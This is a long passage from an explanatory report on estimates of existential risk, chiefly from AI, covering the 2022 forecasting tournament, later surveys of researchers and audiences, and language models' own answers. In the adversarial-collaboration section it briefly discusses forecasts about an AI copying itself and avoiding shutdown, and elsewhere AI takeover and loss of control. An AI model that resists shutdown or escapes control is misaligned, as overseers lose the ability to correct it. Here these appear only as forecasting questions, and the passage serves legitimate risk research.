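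Aird records a more drastic reassessment by James Fodor, who in 2020 put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure. He put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 0.0002%. Fodor said nobody should take these estimates very seriously and that he meant them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Other researchers criticised his inputs.

A blogger who writes as titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, suggests that the act of ranking hazards can itself inflate the highest figures. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten hazards each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be 30 times too high or 30 times too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is

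1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

so the hazard at the top of the list would almost certainly appear to carry a 3% risk. The effect is strongest for the hazards that are hardest to measure, and those are the ones at the top of Ord's table. Correcting for it means pulling uncertain estimates back towards some view of how large such risks usually are. Ord and Thorstad start from very different views on that, so the correction would not bring them to the same number.

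## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first scoring

Ord's table gave one person's judgement, and the Oxford figures came from a questionnaire at a conference. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in 2021 he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, looked for something more systematic and could not find it. They decided to ask a large group the same carefully defined questions and have its members argue about the answers for several months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which they run with Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Karger hoped that the estimates of people who knew the hazards and people who were good at forecasting would move closer together.

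### Who took part

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (One of the institute's online summaries swaps these numbers, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the main questions.) Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute worked with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to recruit the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned that title in the research by Mellers and colleagues or had finished at the top of the company's later tournaments.

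Experts were harder to define. The institute wrote to university departments, laboratories, think tanks and organisations that study existential risk, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Around 30 of the chosen experts specialised in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons. Others worked on climate change or on existential risk in general.

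Karger calls this a convenience sample, made up of people who were willing to take part. The experts were younger on average than most people would expect, and 8 of the 14 specialists in biological risk were graduate students. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long taken extinction risk seriously, so the experts were probably more worried about it than their fields as a whole.

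Some selection also worked in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to join. Three superforecasters turned Karger down because they thought the experts were wrong and didn't expect to enjoy the exercise, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than most.

### Four stages and three kinds of payment

In the first stage, participants made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate teams and could revise them. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked them to debate and revise again. Finally, the merged teams looked at one another's forecasts and had a last chance to change their own. Participants also wrote down their reasons, which by Karger's estimate came to more than five million words.

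The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the organisers gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

For the short-term questions, the institute set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. One simple rule of this kind gives a penalty of

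(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. Saying 2% would raise the expected penalty to 0.096, and saying 30% would raise it to 0.130.

Prizes for accurate forecasts don't work for extinction by 2100, because nobody could collect one for predicting it correctly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because the answers come so slowly. Even knowing the outcome would settle little, as Scott Alexander points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The final median forecasts for extinction from AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters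 by only 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

The institute therefore also paid people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger's team had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions with checkable answers. People paid to match a group of superforecasters did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people who got no reward for their forecasts. The method can only work if the group being predicted is well informed, and nobody has shown that it works for forecasts 80 years ahead.

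The tournament also gave cash prizes for persuasion, based on teammates' votes for the most useful comments and explanations. None of these payments rewarded the accuracy of the headline figures, which are the participants' own beliefs about 2100.

### The medians for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The totals in the first row of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the nuclear figures from its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Williams. The experts are specialists in the hazard concerned, except in the rows for any cause and other natural causes.

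| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

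The two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and similar hazards, which have a long record. They disagreed by a factor of about 8 on extinction from AI, 7 on nuclear weapons and 100 on engineered pathogens. Karger takes this pattern as evidence that the experts were not just careless with small numbers, because careless experts would have overestimated the risk from asteroids too.

The factor of 100 is the least reliable. The organisers kept extinction by disease out of the debates because written discussion might have produced dangerous information, and asked about it only in surveys before and after them. Seven biological experts answered the second survey, and the 1% is their median answer.

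As with the Oxford survey, dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough probability of extinction given a catastrophe. For AI, this is 18% among superforecasters and 25% among experts, so the two groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would cause extinction. For nuclear weapons, it is about 2% and 7%. Even 2% seems high given the famine research, unless the forecasters expected most of the danger to come afterwards.

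The superforecasters also ranked the hazards differently from Ord. He thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while they thought nuclear weapons were about 7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's estimates cover permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that probably doesn't explain so large a reversal.

The superforecasters' medians for the separate hazards add up to about 0.47%, less than half their median of 1% for all causes. Some of the difference may be risk from hazards outside the table, such as climate change, and some may arise only because the medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median for the total. The individual forecasts also varied enormously. Grilo calculated annual risks from them, leaving out answers of exactly zero. Converted back to the whole period, the lowest remaining forecast of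 extinction was about 1 in 100 billion, and 5% of the forecasts were about 1 in 100,000 or lower.

### Reasons for the AI forecasts

The institute's summary of the AI forecasts also covers earlier dates. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, while the median AI expert put it at 0.02% and 1.1%. Hubinger's 2026 estimate of more than 10% within ten years is far above both groups' medians for 2050.

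The participants who were less worried about AI thought that progress would slow down, that researchers would learn to align AI systems, and that governments would keep dangerous ones out of use. They also doubted that any AI could, or would want to, reach every remote community. The more worried participants expected fast progress, thought that safety research was falling behind, and expected people to hand important decisions to AI because it was more efficient.

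Disagreement about the timing of AI explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as AI that could cheaply replace human labour.

| Extinction from AI or after AGI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
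| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row is lower than the tournament medians because not everyone answered the later survey. Under the assumption of AGI, the superforecasters' figure rose more than fourfold and the experts' tripled, but the experts' figure was still six times as high. The two groups were much closer when the period was extended to 2200. The last two rows are also worded slightly differently, as they cover extinction from any cause.

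On nuclear weapons, most forecasters disagreed about how to use the historical record and about nuclear winter. If Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one event in the 77 years up to 2022, the rate of nuclear attack is 1.3% a year. Excluding them because the Second World War was too unusual gives a rate of zero, which forecasters had no agreed way to turn into a probability. One team noted that the choice of whether to count them could change an estimate tenfold or more.

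### Fears that went together

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. This could be a matter of temperament, with some participants gloomy about everything and others too cheerful. Participants may also have reasoned that the world copes badly with shocks, or that AI will make the other dangers worse. Karger says the tournament can't distinguish between these explanations.

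Experts on existential risk in general put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.7%, compared with 0.55% among nuclear specialists and 0.19% among experts from other fields. An interest in extinction seems to have raised the estimates at least as much as knowledge of nuclear weapons did, which makes it harder to treat the experts' figures as specialist knowledge.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting opinions also tend to be better at predicting events, the lower figures deserve more weight.

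That assumption is doubtful. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. A worried participant who wrongly assumed that others were just as worried would score badly but could still be right about AI.

### Few minds changed

Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still eight times as high. On most other questions the groups' forecasts hardly changed, despite the prizes for persuasion.

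Even that fall may have had little to do with debate. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the group of experts changed during the tournament. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring persuasion, though he thinks the final medians would have been similar had everyone stayed. He also suspects that news about AI safety during those months reassured some experts.

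Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate was spread too thinly across the 59 questions and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technology behind modern AI. Alexander quotes his account, which covers only the small part of the tournament he could see. Others complained that replies took more than a week and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who read many of the exchanges, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing". Next time, he would ask fewer questions and give the debate more structure.

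Karger and colleagues argue in their journal article that people who weighed all the evidence impartially should have moved towards each other after months of discussion. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Sceptics may have been just as stubborn, so this does not show which side was wrong.

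### The first scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, out of 172 by the institute's count, which presumably treats the different dates and parts of the original 59 separately. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with each expert judged on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary), which could easily be chance.

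Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the participants' median. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that existing trends would continue. The rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no good evidence that the medians beat the rule of continuing existing trends.

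Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the result that actually occurred on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
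| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI.

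The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-term views to believe, although the organisers had hoped it would. Karger had half expected this, because he had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that they gave similar short-term forecasts. The short-term results could therefore do little to favour one group's views over the other's.

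### Whom to trust

The superforecasters entered the tournament with a record of accurate forecasts, which was a reason to trust them over the experts on questions in general. The 2025 scoring weakens that reason, since they did no better than the experts on these subjects and worse on AI. But it also gives little support to the experts' view of extinction, because the more accurate participants were no more worried than the rest.

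The underestimate of AI progress suggests that both groups' figures for AI are out of date. If AGI by 2070 now looks much more likely than it did to superforecasters in 2022, their conditional forecasts imply a risk nearer 1% than 0.225%, and the experts' imply a risk nearer 6% than 2%. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, a much more capable AI model, most did not want to change their answers.

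Karger warns that both groups could be wrong in the same direction, partly because researchers know so little about how well people judge very small probabilities. Members of the public greatly lowered their estimates when his team showed them the odds of other rare events. He advises anyone using the figures to run their calculations with both groups' forecasts and to be cautious if the conclusion changes. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, and Karger says many of Clancy's results depend on which group's forecasts he uses.

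Some practical choices depend less on which group is right. When the institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 extra researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in the later of two surveys when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The two groups disagreed proportionally more on this than on most of the questions scored so far, so the answer may be more informative.

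### The 2023 follow-up on AI

The tournament's participants may have had too little time for any one subject, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The institute found the worried participants, all of them experts, through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

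*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% by the end of the collaboration, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which AI took control but a large human population and a working economy survived. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the growing attention to AI risk since GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

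Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The researchers next looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In one of the study's examples, a worried participant thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%:

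0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best real cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

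Most of the disagreement was therefore about things nobody will be able to check by 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. This is largely why their estimates of the chance of a bad outcome over the next thousand years were much closer. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to cause extinction, and how well society would respond.

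These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and the tournament's scored questions could not test them against each other. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether people they respected would have changed their minds about AI by 2030. The researchers think this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence.

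## Surveys about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Only about 30 people in the 2022 tournament specialised in AI, and they made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have since put similar questions to thousands of people who work on AI, to leaders of AI safety organisations, to the audience of a public lecture, and to AI models. The table gives the main results.

| Group | Date | Number | Outcome | Horizon | Median | Mean |
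|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 2,704 | "Extremely bad" result for humanity, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | None | 5% | 9% |
| AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 661 | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% | – |
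| AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 655 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Mar 2026 | 89 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience, after the event | Mar 2026 | 89 | The same | None | 60–80% | 56.9% |
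| Panel of AI experts, slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | – | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Panel of AI experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | – | The same | 2100 | 10% | – |
| Language models | Nov 2026 | 241 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | 10.2% |

Each of these outcomes includes futures in which many people survive, so a group's figure for extinction alone should be lower than the figure in its row.

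### AI researchers in 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Nearly all answered two questions about very bad outcomes.

For one question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, known in the survey as high-level machine intelligence. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. Each respondent also received one of three versions of the other question at random. The general version concerned AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version added a limit of 100 years, and a third covered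 only disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI.

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than the general outcome. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general outcome. Survey answers cluster on round numbers, so a few different answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is less sensitive to such changes. It was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the general outcome, a difference small enough to be chance. Even so, the share should have been clearly lower for loss of control. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

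The share who gave at least a 10% chance was 41% for the version with a 100-year limit and 38% for the question about extremely bad outcomes. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

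The researchers were no more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2022, although ChatGPT came out in between. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since the first survey in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Another team asked 524 researchers the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys like these probably mean little.

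Grace, who leads the project, accepts that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. In the *FAQ* that her research organisation, AI Impacts, published to defend the survey's methods, she says there is some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. She also warns that a headline about the "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

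### The dispute over the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and so promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

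Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering. If they had all answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the median would be the answer now at the 41st percentile. That answer is just under 5%, since 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. This suggests that losing people like Dietterich did not change the median much, but 85% of the roughly 20,000 people the survey reached did not take part, and nobody knows what most of them think.

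Grace also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result did not come from committed campaigners. But this doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about framing. When asked for the percentage chance of human extinction, people who have hardly considered the matter may well write a small round number because they have no better estimate.

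In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, more than Grace had, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Instead of asking for probabilities, they asked an open question about what worried the researchers most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%) were all more common answers. The team, at University College London, argues that surveys like Grace's treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

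The two results are compatible. People's greatest worries depend on how soon and how likely something is, as well as how bad it would be, so a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Grace's respondents had similar priorities. When she asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The 3% figure is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about most, but it does not show that the other 97% think the risk is negligible.

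The two teams also dispute each other's samples. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who began the survey out of 99,516 invited. Grace puts it at 4%, which is about the rate when counting only the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan's team used. Her own survey's response rate was 15%. Neither survey had a high response rate, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer both.

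### How far AI has moved since 2023

Grace ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon", and it has apparently not published them since. The latest published answers of this kind are therefore from 2023 and are more than three years old.

The researchers who gave those answers expected slower progress than has occurred. They estimated an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date. They thought that by 2028 AI would have at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents already do work of this kind. The few tasks they placed more than ten years away included solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

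In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. By September 2026 AI had already helped to solve one, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move.

The 2023 forecasts were also inconsistent. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, and others estimated when they would be able to do every *job*. Their answers imply an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs, though a job is little more than a collection of tasks. Since this change in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, the respondents probably do not have firm views about extinction either.

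The effect that faster progress should have on the risk figures is less clear. The question about extremely bad outcomes already assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, so an earlier expected date need not change the answers. For the version with a 100-year limit, earlier arrival leaves more years in which such an outcome could occur. And if the danger comes from having too little time to prepare, faster progress should raise every figure.

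### What the 2026 expert panel forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025, tested this last idea directly. The panel consists of about 60 superforecasters, some 1,400 members of the public and a group of AI experts, who answer new questions every few weeks or months. In the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers.

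| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are not extinction forecasts, since 7.4 billion people would still be alive if 10% of today's population died. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio held here, the experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 would be about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because it comes from different people's forecasts four years earlier.

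An overall figure would depend on how likely each scenario is. If the two were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be 6%. The slow scenario already looks out of date in mathematics and programming, but AI's progress with physical tasks has been less dramatic, and the rapid scenario requires progress in both areas by 2030.

The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The panel's experts gave a slightly lower figure even for a scenario with rapid progress, which is more dangerous. The gap is probably due to differences between the two groups. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, and the new panel may have fewer such members. Experts may also have become calmer as AI has improved.

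Panellists who expected a high risk and those who expected a low one agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective measures before a tenth of humanity was at risk. Most panellists expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022 superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction from AI, so they may doubt that such disasters would grow into extinction.

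The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% in the rapid scenario, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. The experts disagreed partly over what counts as an AI catastrophe. Several panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Someone who thinks that way might classify a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe if AI had helped to plan it. Other panellists treated war and disease as separate dangers.

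### People who already took the danger seriously

People who chose to work on the problem give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and they ranged from 5% to 95%.

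The question did not mention AI, though most of the respondents work on AI and their median date for AI that could automate over 90% of jobs was 2033. One respondent thought most of the danger lay in other consequences of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Respondents also meant different things by disempowerment. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today had disappeared. Another put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

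Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI systems took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of literal extinction over the following 300 years. On that guess, a 25% chance of an AI takeover implies about a 6% chance of extinction, some of which would fall after 2100.

People who think AI is safe, or that powerful AI is centuries away, rarely become leaders in AI safety, so a high median is unsurprising. One critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers agreed that the sample was skewed, but doubted that the essays they had circulated beforehand influenced the answers much. The 25% is close to the 20% that the worried group gave in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in 2023, on a narrower definition.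 That suggests this community's opinion has been fairly stable, but it is very little evidence about AI itself.

Modest evidence suggests that people worried about AI can forecast its short-term progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. In Grace's survey, 38% gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. The group's median forecasts of 2025 results on tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. But accurate forecasts of one year's test scores don't show that someone is right about extinction, and in the 2022 tournament short-term accuracy was unrelated to how worried people were.

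An audience at Harvard University gave higher estimates still. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey used the general version of Grace's question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption rules out government intervention, so it probably raised the estimates.

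Respondents chose from seven ranges. Most did not change their answer, and the mean rose by only about 6 percentage points, although the median moved up a whole range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 35 who did change, 29 went up and 6 went down. The effect was greatest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

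The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its starting figure can't be generalized to other groups. The change is more interesting because the same people answered twice. It may partly reflect politeness to the speaker, who was also one of the researchers, although the survey was anonymous. A survey taken minutes after a talk also can't show whether the effect lasts. The result at least suggests that people new to the question can change their answers a lot in an hour, and most of the AI researchers in Grace's sample were also fairly new to it.

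### Language models' answers

On 6 November 2026 a psychologist at the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general version of Grace's question, five times at each setting for how long a model reasons. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers who had answered the same question. The models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

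Kauk warns against reading this as the independent judgement of 241 experts. Developers train language models on human writing, which probably includes the published surveys and may include the question he used. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also adjust how their models answer sensitive questions. The 10% is therefore likely to be an average of what people have written, and he fears it could give users the impression of a consensus that people do not share.

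The size of the sample adds little for the same reason. If n answers are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation ρ with one another, averaging them is only as useful as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent respondents. With a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth fewer than ten. Nobody knows the true correlation, but models trained on much the same text probably share many of their errors.

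Kauk did find that the typical estimate rose with a model's price, from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million tokens (fragments of text) to 13.2% for those that cost $16. More expensive models are usually more capable. He considers whether capable models have some knowledge of what they can do, but says his results don't show this. A more mundane explanation is that larger models have retained more of the literature on AI risk. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts against the idea that the estimates reflect AI's growing abilities. Kauk suggests repeating the test on models whose training data leaves out published estimates.

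### Individual figures

Public attention has gone mostly to individuals' estimates. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. TechSpot reports that Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon by estimating the risk at over 10% within a decade, thinks the risk from current models is low. He worries about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves, so his estimate depends on how he expects AI to progress as well as how dangerous he thinks such a system would be.

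Others have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor agree on a slowdown. Unlike Hubinger's 10%, Williams's figure is conditional, so he could in principle think the overall risk is much lower than 70%.

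One person may also give more than one estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about 20% for an AI takeover. Hinton's well-known estimate of 10 to 20% takes other people's opinions into account, while his own impression is above 50%.

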